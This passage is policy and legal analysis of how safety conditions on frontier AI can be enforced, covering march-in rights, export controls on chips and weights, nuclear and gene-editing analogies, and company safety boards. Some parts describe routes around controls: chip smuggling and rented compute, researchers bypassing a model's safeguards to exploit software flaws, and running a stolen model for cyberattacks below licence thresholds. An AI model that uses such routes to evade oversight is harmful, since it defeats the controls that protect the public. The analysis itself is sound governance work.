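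The method may be patentable, but the weights themselves are a list of numbers and probably could not be patented. American courts reject patents on abstract ideas and pure mathematics, but they have upheld some patents on ways of making computers work better. Federal research already produces many patents in computing. Computer technology was the sixth most common category among patents that disclosed federal funding and had application dates from 2000 to 2024.

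Keeping the method secret does not take it outside the Act, which covers inventions that are *or may be* patentable. A university that hid the method would risk losing it to the government. If the weights cannot be patented, however, they are not an invention under the Act, whether or not they are secret, and the agency could not march in on them even if federal money had paid for the whole training run.

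The developer's other techniques are also hard to obtain. An agency cannot demand licences to a recipient's privately funded inventions unless the head of the agency approved such a term in the funding agreement and justified it in writing. The agency must also find that others need those inventions to use the federally funded one. A frontier model probably depends on hundreds of techniques, many of which the developer has never patented or published.

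With a forced licence, a rival that has no copy of the weights could use the training method without fear of a patent suit. It would not receive the weights, the training data or any chips, and would still need billions of dollars to train its own model. A maker of generic drugs is in a much better position, because a drug's formula is public and the pills are often cheap to make.

The licence would be worth more to a company that already had the weights, as Microsoft did with GPT-3. But it would protect that company only from a patent claim, and the developer could still sue it for breach of contract or misuse of trade secrets.

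The government could also use the method itself. A separate statute lets it use any patented invention without the owner's permission, regardless of who paid for the research, and the owner can sue only for money. Neither that statute nor the free licence under Bayh-Dole requires the developer to hand over a file.

### Why march-in is a poor tool for restraint

Congress designed march-in rights for owners who share an invention too little, so a successful petition would let more people use it. A safety condition on a frontier model will usually need to restrict access instead, by keeping the model from certain users or delaying its release until somebody has tested it.

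The health and safety ground does not solve this problem. If a model could help someone create a dangerous virus, an agency might well find an unmet safety need, but the Act would then let it license the underlying invention to another company. The original developer could carry on as before, and any safety conditions in the new licence would bind only the new licensee.

An agency could try to order an *exclusive* licence, which normally shuts out everyone else, including the owner. In theory, this could restrict a dangerous training method to one careful company. The developer would still keep the weights it had already trained, however, and the order would be the most aggressive use of a power that no court has examined. The owner would also have a stronger claim for compensation than Harvard would have over an ordinary non-exclusive licence.

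March-in could still help when safety depends on sharing. A developer might hold an exclusive licence to a federally funded method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users, and refuse to let competitors use it. An agency could reasonably find that this left a safety need unmet. Other developers could then build the method into their own models without a copy of anyone's weights.

An agency that expects to need the power to restrict an invention's use should obtain that power before it funds the research. The Act lets an agency keep ownership of inventions from a particular project in "exceptional circumstances" if it explains why doing so better serves the Act's aims. As the patent's owner, the government could refuse to license a dangerous method to anyone. Some proposals would create a regulator that could block a model's release. Its power would be much broader, because it would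 not depend on who paid for the research.

### Rights in software and data

Federal contracts also give the government rights in software and technical data, whether or not anything is patented. Part 27.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires civilian agencies to include terms on who may use, copy and disclose such material, according to the Council on Governmental Relations, an association of research universities. The Department of Defense has its own rules, under which the government's rights depend largely on who paid for development.

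| Who paid for the software | Government's usual rights under a defence contract | Could it give the software to another company? |
|---|---|---|
| The government | Unlimited | Yes, for any purpose |
| Both | Government purpose rights, normally for five years and then unlimited | At first, only for government work |
| The company, for a product not sold commercially | Restricted | Only in narrow cases |
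| The company, for a commercial product | Those in the company's ordinary licence, unless the parties agree otherwise | Only if the licence allows it |

These rules fit weights better than patent law does because they can apply to a file, but it is still unclear whether weights count as software. The defence rules define software to include source code, algorithms and formulae but exclude databases. Weights are a list of learned numbers, which partly resembles both software and a database.

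Fine-tuning would make the classification harder. If the Pentagon paid a developer to adapt a commercial model to intelligence work, the developer might store the changes in a small separate file. The government could then have unlimited rights in that file but only a commercial licence for the original model, which the file needs to work. If the training instead changed all the original weights, nobody could separate what public money paid for from the rest.

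The government can also hold rights in software without having a copy of it. To get a copy, it needs a contract that requires delivery or includes a clause letting it order delivery later. The standard defence clause for later orders covers software produced under the contract and runs for three years after the government accepts the work. An official who negotiates these terms well can get a working copy of a model, which march-in cannot provide. But the developer keeps its own copy, so data rights also add a user without restraining the developer.

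### Secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government restrict the disclosure of inventions. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep it secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the right to a patent and face up to two years in prison. Several thousand orders are in force at any time.

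Unlike march-in, a secrecy order can apply to inventions made without federal funding, and the inventor cannot delay it through years of appeals. The Act lets the inventor claim compensation for the damage an order causes. Such an order could be a serious safeguard if a new training method would help other countries or criminals build dangerous models.

A patent secrecy order would do little to control a finished model. The order covers the invention described in the patent application, and weights are unlikely to be part of one. It also restricts disclosure more than use. A developer could probably keep training models with the secret method and selling access to them, as long as customers could not learn the method from the models' answers.

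A developer can also avoid secrecy orders by not applying for a patent. The Bayh-Dole Act limits that choice for federally funded inventions, because a recipient that wants to keep ownership has to apply, which gives defence agencies a chance to intervene. A company that trains a dangerous model with private money and keeps its methods as trade secrets doesn't have to submit anything to the Patent Office.

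## Licences for dual-use technology and whether their conditions hold

March-in rights do not apply to a model built with private money, but export controls can apply to American technology regardless of who paid for it. These controls cover dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military or otherwise dangerous uses. Instead of refusing to export such technology, a government can license it and attach conditions. Suppliers of computer chips, nuclear fuel and gene-editing tools have tried this, with very different results.

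### What an American export licence requires

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence, normally after consulting the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. A licence can name the buyer, the site and the permitted use, and can forbid the buyer to resell the goods without further permission. The United States also claims authority over controlled goods after they leave the country. A Malaysian company that resells a controlled chip to a Chinese company can therefore break American law even if no American takes part.

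BIS officials may visit a buyer before deciding on a licence, or afterwards to see whether the goods are where they should be. They completed more than 1,500 of these checks in the year to September 2023, a record at the time, while the bureau handled roughly 38,000 licence applications.

Follow-up visits may also reveal little about whether buyers are meeting licence conditions. In 2004 GAO examined 7,680 licences that the Commerce Department had approved for "countries of concern" over three years. Officials had made follow-up visits for 428 of them, or about 6 percent. They often did not check the licence conditions, many lacked the training to judge whether the buyer was complying, and some buyers did not know what the conditions were. China also limited access to the sites. The audit is old, but the weakness of these checks is more worrying for AI chips, because an inspector who counts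 the servers in a data centre cannot see who is using them from abroad.

BIS has had more success when it threatens to cut off supplies. Under a policy it adopted in October 2022, if a foreign government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS may place extra restrictions on the buyer. After another 60 days, it may add the buyer to the Entity List, which cuts it off from most American technology. In August 2023 the bureau lifted the first level of restrictions on 27 Chinese organisations because it had been able to complete its checks.

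Someone who deliberately breaks export rules can face 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation, but losing access to American suppliers can hurt a company more. In 2017 the Chinese phone maker ZTE admitted sending American equipment to Iran and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. A year later the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff responsible, and it banned American companies from supplying ZTE. Within a month ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. President Trump then intervened, and the department lifted the ban in return for another $1 billion, a new board and ten years of outside monitoring. The ban worked because ZTE could not make its phones without American parts, but it also became something to bargain with in wider talks with China.

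### Smuggled chips and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, and began to judge each application individually. According to Baker McKenzie, the conditions include certification that the United States has enough supply, independent testing in the United States, and safeguards on who buys the chips and who can use them remotely. Testing before shipment can confirm how powerful a chip is, but it can't confirm who will use it later.

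Many chips reach China without a licence. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They also found that BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced a case in which a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or roughly 5,000 chips at about $30,000 each, some of them relabelled with a fake brand name.

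Some chips may have reached Chinese companies because of confusion about the rules. Quartz (2026) explains that Chinese companies may have bought advanced processors through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia after the US government stopped enforcing a broader rule in May 2025. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply such chips to a company headquartered in China, even through a subsidiary elsewhere. The bureau said this requirement had been in place since 2023.

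Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was working to strengthen its safeguards (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Senators asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren asking why "our government let him do that". Export controls rely heavily on sellers to vet their customers, but a seller that asks too many questions may lose the sale.

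Instead of smuggling chips, a Chinese company can also rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, is meant to stop this. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, although American companies there are mostly exempt.

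Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at a typical 40 percent of their top speed, these chips would need about 12 years to train a model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so anyone training a frontier model in one place would exceed the threshold. The rule also adds together data centres that work as one, so a company cannot avoid it just by spreading a training run across several buildings.

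The rule goes further than a contract could because it also applies to later owners of the chips. If a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive, the new use can require a licence even if the current holder had no part in the original sale.

It is too early to know whether the rule will work, but data centres that want Nvidia's next chips have a strong reason to comply, because BIS has threatened "future export restrictions" against those that do not.

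### The rule that would have controlled weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which created an export category for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with an exception for companies from close allies. The rule would also have applied to some weights trained outside the United States, if the computers used to train them depended on American technology.

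The American export rule did not cover models whose weights anyone could download, or closed models less powerful than the best of those. This made sense, because requiring a licence to export a model is pointless if anyone can download a better one. But a developer in another country could therefore narrow the rule by publishing the weights of a strong model.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule aimed to give buyers advanced models and chips on condition that they accepted safety and security measures. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department said that it would not enforce it, so nobody found out whether this approach would work.

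The department objected mainly to how the rule treated chips and other countries. Kharon quotes its complaints that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Nvidia had opposed the rule too. The control on weights could have survived both objections, since it affected only a few closed models and did not restrict Nvidia's chip sales. It disappeared mainly because it was part of the same rule.

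The rule nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from May, found that the 2025 rule was still legally in effect and that the press release suspending it was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removed the category for weights without replacing it.

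### A licence requirement by letter

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to the models. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit software flaws.

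Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which found "significant progress". He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. DW reports that Anthropic had first agreed to look for and fix security problems and to cooperate with the government on a protocol for AI models.

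This was a very effective way to obtain conditions, because the Commerce Department took two products off the market in a day. NIH had used the threat of march-in similarly, but it could only threaten to license a patent after years of argument. House members questioned this use of export controls in a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July the head of BIS told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The secretary can also drop the conditions easily, and the terms of Anthropic's promises are mostly private.

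The order may also have exceeded the department's authority. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who sends a question to a model receives an answer but never sees the technology behind it, so the developer has not exported the technology. BIS took a similar position on cloud software in three published opinions, the last in 2014. The best counter-argument is that a rival can train a copy of a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, which Anthropic has warned about. But the essay points out that people can also work out a program's source code from its object code, and the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export of the source.

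The argument is much weaker for the weights themselves. According to the same essay, giving a foreign national access to weights probably does count as releasing technology. The government could therefore send another letter to a developer about to deliver weights to a foreign partner, and would have a better case than it had in June. Without such a letter, a developer can probably send unpublished weights to most countries without a licence, as long as neither the recipient nor its purpose is already restricted.

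### Microsoft's promises about G42

Microsoft attached conditions on AI technology to a private deal with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose links to China had worried American officials. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies signed what Microsoft called a binding agreement on security and responsible use, backed by assurances to the American and Emirati governments, but they have not published the agreement.

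The following month, Smith told Reuters that the partnership might eventually involve transferring model weights. He said that if G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could impose financial penalties and take it to arbitration in London, which would let Microsoft pursue G42's assets in many countries without going through the Emirati courts. He also acknowledged that nobody could yet keep weights encrypted while a model was running, and said that Microsoft had considered housing them in a separate, restricted part of a data centre.

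By Smith's account, then, Microsoft would enforce the main conditions on G42. Microsoft knows the technology and would probably notice a problem before an official did. But it would have to start arbitration against a partner in which it had invested $1.5 billion, over a breach that might embarrass Microsoft too. If the US government cared more about the breach than Microsoft did, the agreement might not give the government the right to start arbitration itself.

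The government's power came mainly from chip licences. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the Emirates under licences from the Biden administration, and that the Trump administration had since licensed the equivalent of another 60,400. At least one licence reportedly required Microsoft to keep people working for Chinese organisations out of the site. Microsoft could lose the next licence if it ignored the conditions of the last one, so it has good reason to watch G42 closely.

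No breach of the agreement between Microsoft and G42 has become public, but this is weak evidence of compliance because the terms are secret and the companies do most of the checking. Microsoft also runs its own data centres in the United Arab Emirates and offers AI models there as a service. There is no public evidence that G42 has received the weights of a frontier model, so the hardest part of the agreement may never have been tested.

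### Nuclear fuel and the right to say no

The United Arab Emirates accepted stricter terms for nuclear technology, promising in a 2009 agreement with the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel. Both processes have civilian uses but can also produce material for a bomb.

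Other American agreements usually allow these activities only with Washington's consent. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, the United States must normally keep a veto over enriching, reprocessing or passing on the material it supplies. The veto also covers material that a partner produces in an American-supplied reactor. An equivalent term for AI would cover a model that a partner trains on the outputs of the model it received. If the partner tests a nuclear bomb, the United States can demand its material and equipment back.

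Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check whether civilian material stays in civilian use. They make roughly 3,000 visits a year, and also use cameras and seals. The basic calculation is simple:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15, it should have 105 at the end. If inspectors find only 97 kilograms, then 8 are missing, which is the amount the IAEA assumes is enough for a first bomb. Measurements have errors, so a large plant can lose track of that much without any theft, but the method works because nobody can remove plutonium and leave the same amount behind. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file intact, so the same calculation would never show anything missing.

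India's first nuclear test shows why inspection and clear wording matter. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use them for peaceful purposes, but the deal included no international inspections. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from the reactor and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but India kept the plutonium and the knowledge.

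Suppliers responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments and sets common conditions on exports so that a buyer cannot simply go to a less demanding seller. In the mid-1970s, South Korea arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. It gave up the plant in 1976 after the United States and Canada threatened to withhold help with reactors it wanted. South Korea also depended on American troops for its defence, which gave the United States leverage that few suppliers have.

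Consent rights can still be hard to monitor. GAO found in 2011 that American agencies could not fully account for the nuclear material their country had sent abroad. In a 1993 review, the agencies could verify the location of only 1,160 of an estimated 17,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. American teams that visited foreign sites between 1994 and 2010 found that the sites met international security guidelines only about half the time. The agreements did not require partners to report regularly where the material was, which shows that reporting must be required even for goods that can be counted.

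Inspectors also cannot stop a government that is willing to accept the consequences. In 1992, IAEA samples suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The country expelled the inspectors ten years later and tested its first bomb in 2006.

### Gene editing and a licensor's conscience

The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, relies on patents instead of inspectors to enforce its licence conditions. It holds patents on using CRISPR-Cas9, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, in plant and animal cells. In September 2016 it licensed the tool to the seed company Monsanto for use in crops. The licence prohibited Monsanto from using it for gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, for work on tobacco for smoking, or for sterile seeds, which farmers would have to buy again each year.

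The institute wrote these conditions without any law requiring them. A company that breaks them can lose its licence, and if it carries on, the owners can sue it for patent infringement. A farmer whose fields were harmed by a gene drive could not enforce the licence, because the farmer is not a party to it and does not own the patents. Enforcement therefore depends on whether the licensor notices a breach and is willing to pay for a lawsuit.

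There is no publicly known breach of these bans or lawsuit over them. The conditions may work, but Monsanto had already promised in 1999 not to sell sterile seeds, and it had little commercial interest in the other two uses. The lack of known breaches is therefore weak evidence that such a ban would hold if a forbidden use were worth billions of dollars. There is also no public inspection programme that would reveal a secret breach.

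Such licences do not bind people who never sign them. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. The technique was in textbooks and the materials were easy to buy, so he did not need Broad's help. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine for practising medicine illegally. Criminal law applied to him whether or not he had a licence, but the court punished him only after the children were born.

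Broad is still in a stronger position than most AI developers. Until its patents expire, it can enforce them against people without a licence as well as licensees, while a developer that copied Broad's approach could probably rely on little beyond its contract and trade secret law.

### What weights have in common with each

Four features help explain which conditions held: few suppliers, a buyer's continuing dependence on them, inspection, and goods that somebody can count.

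| Feature | AI chips | Nuclear material | Gene editing | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Yes, at the leading edge | Yes, and most coordinate | Few patent owners, but many sellers of materials | Yes for the newest models; far less for older ones |
| Continuing dependence | Strong, because chips become outdated | Strong for fuel and parts | Weak once a laboratory knows the method | Strong for access through a service; weak once a partner has a copy |
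| Inspection | Occasional visits | Regular international visits | No public programme | No established inspectorate |
| Countable | Yes, but small enough to smuggle | Yes, within measurement error | No | No |

Weights have the first two features as long as the developer keeps the weights itself. The June 2026 order took effect immediately because Anthropic still controlled every machine that gave customers access to Fable and Mythos. A partner that wants the developer's next model also has a reason to respect the conditions on the current one, much as Microsoft has a reason not to jeopardise its next chip licence. That incentive weakens if the partner learns to build its own models, or if the current model is already good enough for its purposes.

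An open release removes the last of these advantages. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, and that export controls can then work only at other chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious one, since nobody can run a large model without them and inspectors can at least count them.

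But controls on chips restrain training much better than use. A model with 1 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the model, and two ordinary servers with eight chips each can run it for a small group of users. The November rule's threshold of about 760 chips would allow 47 such pairs of servers. A group that wanted to use a stolen model for cyberattacks could therefore stay far below the limit.

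## Who can enforce a safety term in an AI agreement

No agency checks compliance with private AI agreements, so a safety term in one is useful only if somebody has the legal right to enforce it and a reason to do so. The best-documented case involves the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI created to review models before release. In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval.

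### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft (2023) described the board in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies set up its procedures in 2021, before any law required them. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. Staff documented in detail how they had identified, measured and reduced risks. Microsoft wrote that the companies had reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4, and that it afterwards reviewed the safety of its own products separately. The paper leaves out the thresholds, who sat on the board and what would happen if one company went ahead without approval.

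In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times, in an article republished by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4, and colleagues told him that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board had approved it.

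Microsoft has since confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. Microsoft's confirmation establishes which model it used, but the claim that the test lacked approval still rests on former employees and on reporters, including Keach Hagey, whose book on OpenAI is the subject of *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Their accounts agree, though they may share some sources.

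OpenAI's directors learned of the test late. One of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. According to Hagey, Altman also told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

The 2026 trial added evidence that OpenAI may have bypassed the safety board too. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the board's review, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Futurism reports that she testified he had wrongly claimed the company's lawyers had approved skipping the review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, said a nonprofit's directors could not accept such conduct even if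 the model turned out to be safe. But according to Piedmont Exedra, he was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove the facts, and the jury never ruled on them.

Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, told The New Yorker that the Indian test had been "kind of completely ignored". No public account mentions a penalty, a lawsuit or any loss of access for Microsoft. OpenAI had a strong reason to avoid a dispute, since Microsoft invested another $10 billion in it the following year. It is unclear whether Microsoft's licence required the safety board's approval. If the board was only a working arrangement, Microsoft broke no contract by running the test without its approval.

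### Conditions and covenants

If the licence did require the board's approval, the consequences of a release without it would depend on the wording. "Microsoft may release a model only if the board has approved it" is a condition, which limits the licence itself. A release without approval is then unlicensed and can end Microsoft's right to use the model. "Microsoft will obtain the board's approval before releasing a model" is a covenant, a promise that doesn't limit the licence. If Microsoft breaks it, the licence continues and OpenAI has a claim, usually for damages. The companies can agree that a breach also lets OpenAI terminate the licence, and a court may allow termination anyway if the breach is serious enough.

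Judges look for phrases such as "provided that" or "only if" to decide whether a term is a condition of the licence. Where the wording is unclear, American courts tend to treat the term as a covenant, because losing a whole licence over one breach is a harsh result.

A condition is strongest when breaking it also infringes an intellectual property right. Robert Jacobsen published free software for model railways under a licence that required anyone who redistributed it to credit the authors and describe their changes. A company used his code without doing so. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that these terms were conditions, so the company could be liable for copyright infringement as well as breach of contract. The company later agreed to pay $100,000 and stop using the code.

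Two years after that ruling, the Ninth Circuit limited this approach in a case about the game World of Warcraft, whose licence banned bots (programs that play automatically). The court held that a player who used a bot broke a contract but did not infringe copyright, because copyright covers acts such as copying, not how people play a game. A ban on using a model to design weapons is much more like the ban on bots than like Jacobsen's terms. So even if courts decided that weights were copyrightable, a licensor would probably have to enforce limits on their use through contract law alone.

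Trade secret law may offer some help in enforcing a safety term while the weights stay private, because a court can order a partner to stop using a secret in ways it wasn't permitted to. A safety condition in a private licence is therefore easier to enforce than the same condition in a licence for weights that anyone can download.

### When a court will order performance

Damages are the normal remedy for a broken contract. A judge will order a party to keep its promise, or forbid it to break the promise, only if money would not be an adequate remedy. The judge must also be able to state exactly what the party has to do. An order not to release a named model before a named board approves it is easy to write and check, but an order to maintain "appropriate" safeguards would require the judge to supervise a technology that changes every few months.

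A dangerous release may cause harm within days, so the other party would need a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the trial. To get one, it must usually show that it is likely to win and that it will otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. Courts also consider the public interest, but mainly when deciding whether to grant an order that the party needs for its own protection.

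### Harm that falls on outsiders

Suppose Microsoft skips a review required by its contract with OpenAI and releases a model that criminals use to shut down the computers of 20 hospitals. The attack costs the hospitals $500 million. OpenAI spends $2 million dealing with angry customers and sues Microsoft. OpenAI can recover about $2 million, because contract damages compensate the claimant for its own loss. If OpenAI had lost nothing, it would win only a token sum.

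The companies could try to solve this by agreeing in advance that a company that skips a review must pay $500 million. American courts enforce such a clause only if the amount is a reasonable estimate of the other party's loss, and treat anything far above that as a penalty. A right to suspend the licence or withhold the next model would work better, since OpenAI could use it without proving any loss.

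The hospitals could sue on the contract only if Microsoft and OpenAI had intended to give them that right. Large commercial contracts often state that they give outsiders no rights. Even an agreement with the government for the benefit of a particular group may not let that group sue. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let public health clinics sue drug companies for breaking price agreements with the federal government, although those agreements existed to get the clinics cheaper drugs.

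The hospitals would have a better chance with a negligence claim, which does not depend on the contract. But they would have to prove that Microsoft owed them a duty of care and that the missing review made the attack possible. Many courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. And the hospitals could sue only after the harm had happened, whereas a safety review is supposed to prevent it.

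### "Appropriate safety guardrails"

The October 2025 agreement extended Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". This phrase could be a condition on Microsoft's rights or a promise about Microsoft's conduct. It also does not specify who must provide the guardrails. Microsoft might have to add filters to its products, or OpenAI might be allowed to train refusals into a model before delivering it.

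On the published wording alone, a court would probably find a covenant. "With" is weaker than "only if", and if the term were a condition, Microsoft could lose technology on which it has built much of its business. To decide what was "appropriate", a judge would probably consider the safeguards OpenAI used on its own version of the model, both companies' published policies and the practice of other developers. That evidence would be enough to show a breach if Microsoft removed every filter, but it would rarely settle a sincere disagreement about whether the filters were strong enough.

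OpenAI would also have to be willing to sue a major shareholder that supplies many of its computers. Its best argument for an injunction would be damage to its reputation, which is hard to measure in money. A stronger clause would list the safeguards Microsoft must have in place to run such a model, appoint an independent reviewer to check them, and suspend Microsoft's right to run the model within 24 hours if the reviewer found them missing. OpenAI could then act without proving a loss or asking a judge to decide what "appropriate" means.

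### Use limits on open weights

Developers that publish their weights often attach lists of forbidden uses. Meta's Llama licences include an acceptable use policy, and a user who breaks it can lose the licence and have to delete the model. In 2022, the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion adopted a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which also requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same limits on the next user. This creates a chain of contracts that ends when someone shares the file without the terms.

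No court is known to have enforced a limit of this kind. In the clearest public breach, researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army used a Llama model to build a tool for military intelligence, Reuters reported in November 2024. Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its policy, which prohibited military applications, but it did not announce a lawsuit. To sue, it would have needed a court with jurisdiction over Chinese military institutes, and it would have had to show what it lost from the use of a model it gave away. Meta could also relax the ban itself, and within days of the report it announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

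These limits may still influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, because such companies often avoid software with unclear terms. They are much less likely to deter the users a weapons ban is most needed to stop.

### Partners and shareholders

The natural party to enforce a safety term is a contract partner, but it often profits from the conduct it would have to stop. Microsoft once had effective approval rights over OpenAI's major corporate transactions, and its witness at the trial acknowledged that it had never rejected a request, according to GeekWire. Microsoft had at one point supplied 98 percent of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit arm, so refusing a request would often have reduced the value of its own investment. These were business approvals, so they are only indirect evidence of how a partner would enforce a safety term.

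Under Delaware law, shareholders with at least 2 percent of a public benefit corporation's shares can sue if its directors fail to weigh its public purpose against profit. At the $852 billion valuation OpenAI reached in 2026, that stake is worth about $17 billion. Microsoft qualifies easily, and Amazon probably does after investing $50 billion, but both sell access to OpenAI's models. After a stock market listing, shareholders who together hold $2 million of stock could sue. The law would still protect directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in the outcome. Members of the public cannot sue under this law, even though they are supposed to benefit from the company's public purpose.

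### A founder's lawsuit

Musk sued as a co-founder and donor to enforce OpenAI's founding purpose. He argued that his contributions had created a charitable trust, that Altman and Brockman had breached it by turning OpenAI into a commercial company, and that Microsoft had helped them. He asked the court to move $150 billion into a charitable trust and undo the for-profit structure.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to decide unanimously that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Goldman (2026) explained in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, along with the claim against Microsoft. According to The Decoder, the jury answered only the questions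 on its form about time limits, so the case did not settle whether OpenAI had broken a trust or whether a donor could enforce one.

Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Public reports do not show whether he has filed the appeal. It would be difficult to win because the jury's decision about when the three-year limit ran out was a finding of fact, which appeals courts seldom overturn.

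Time limits on lawsuits make it particularly hard to protect a mission that a company abandons gradually. OpenAI became more commercial in stages from 2019. Someone who objects may be unable to show much harm after the first step, and may then miss the deadline to sue while waiting for clear evidence. Musk also ran a competing AI company by the time he sued, which made it easy for OpenAI to question his motives.

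### The attorneys general of Delaware and California

State attorneys general can avoid the two main obstacles that private claimants face, because they can sue on behalf of the public and do not have to show that they lost money themselves. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state.

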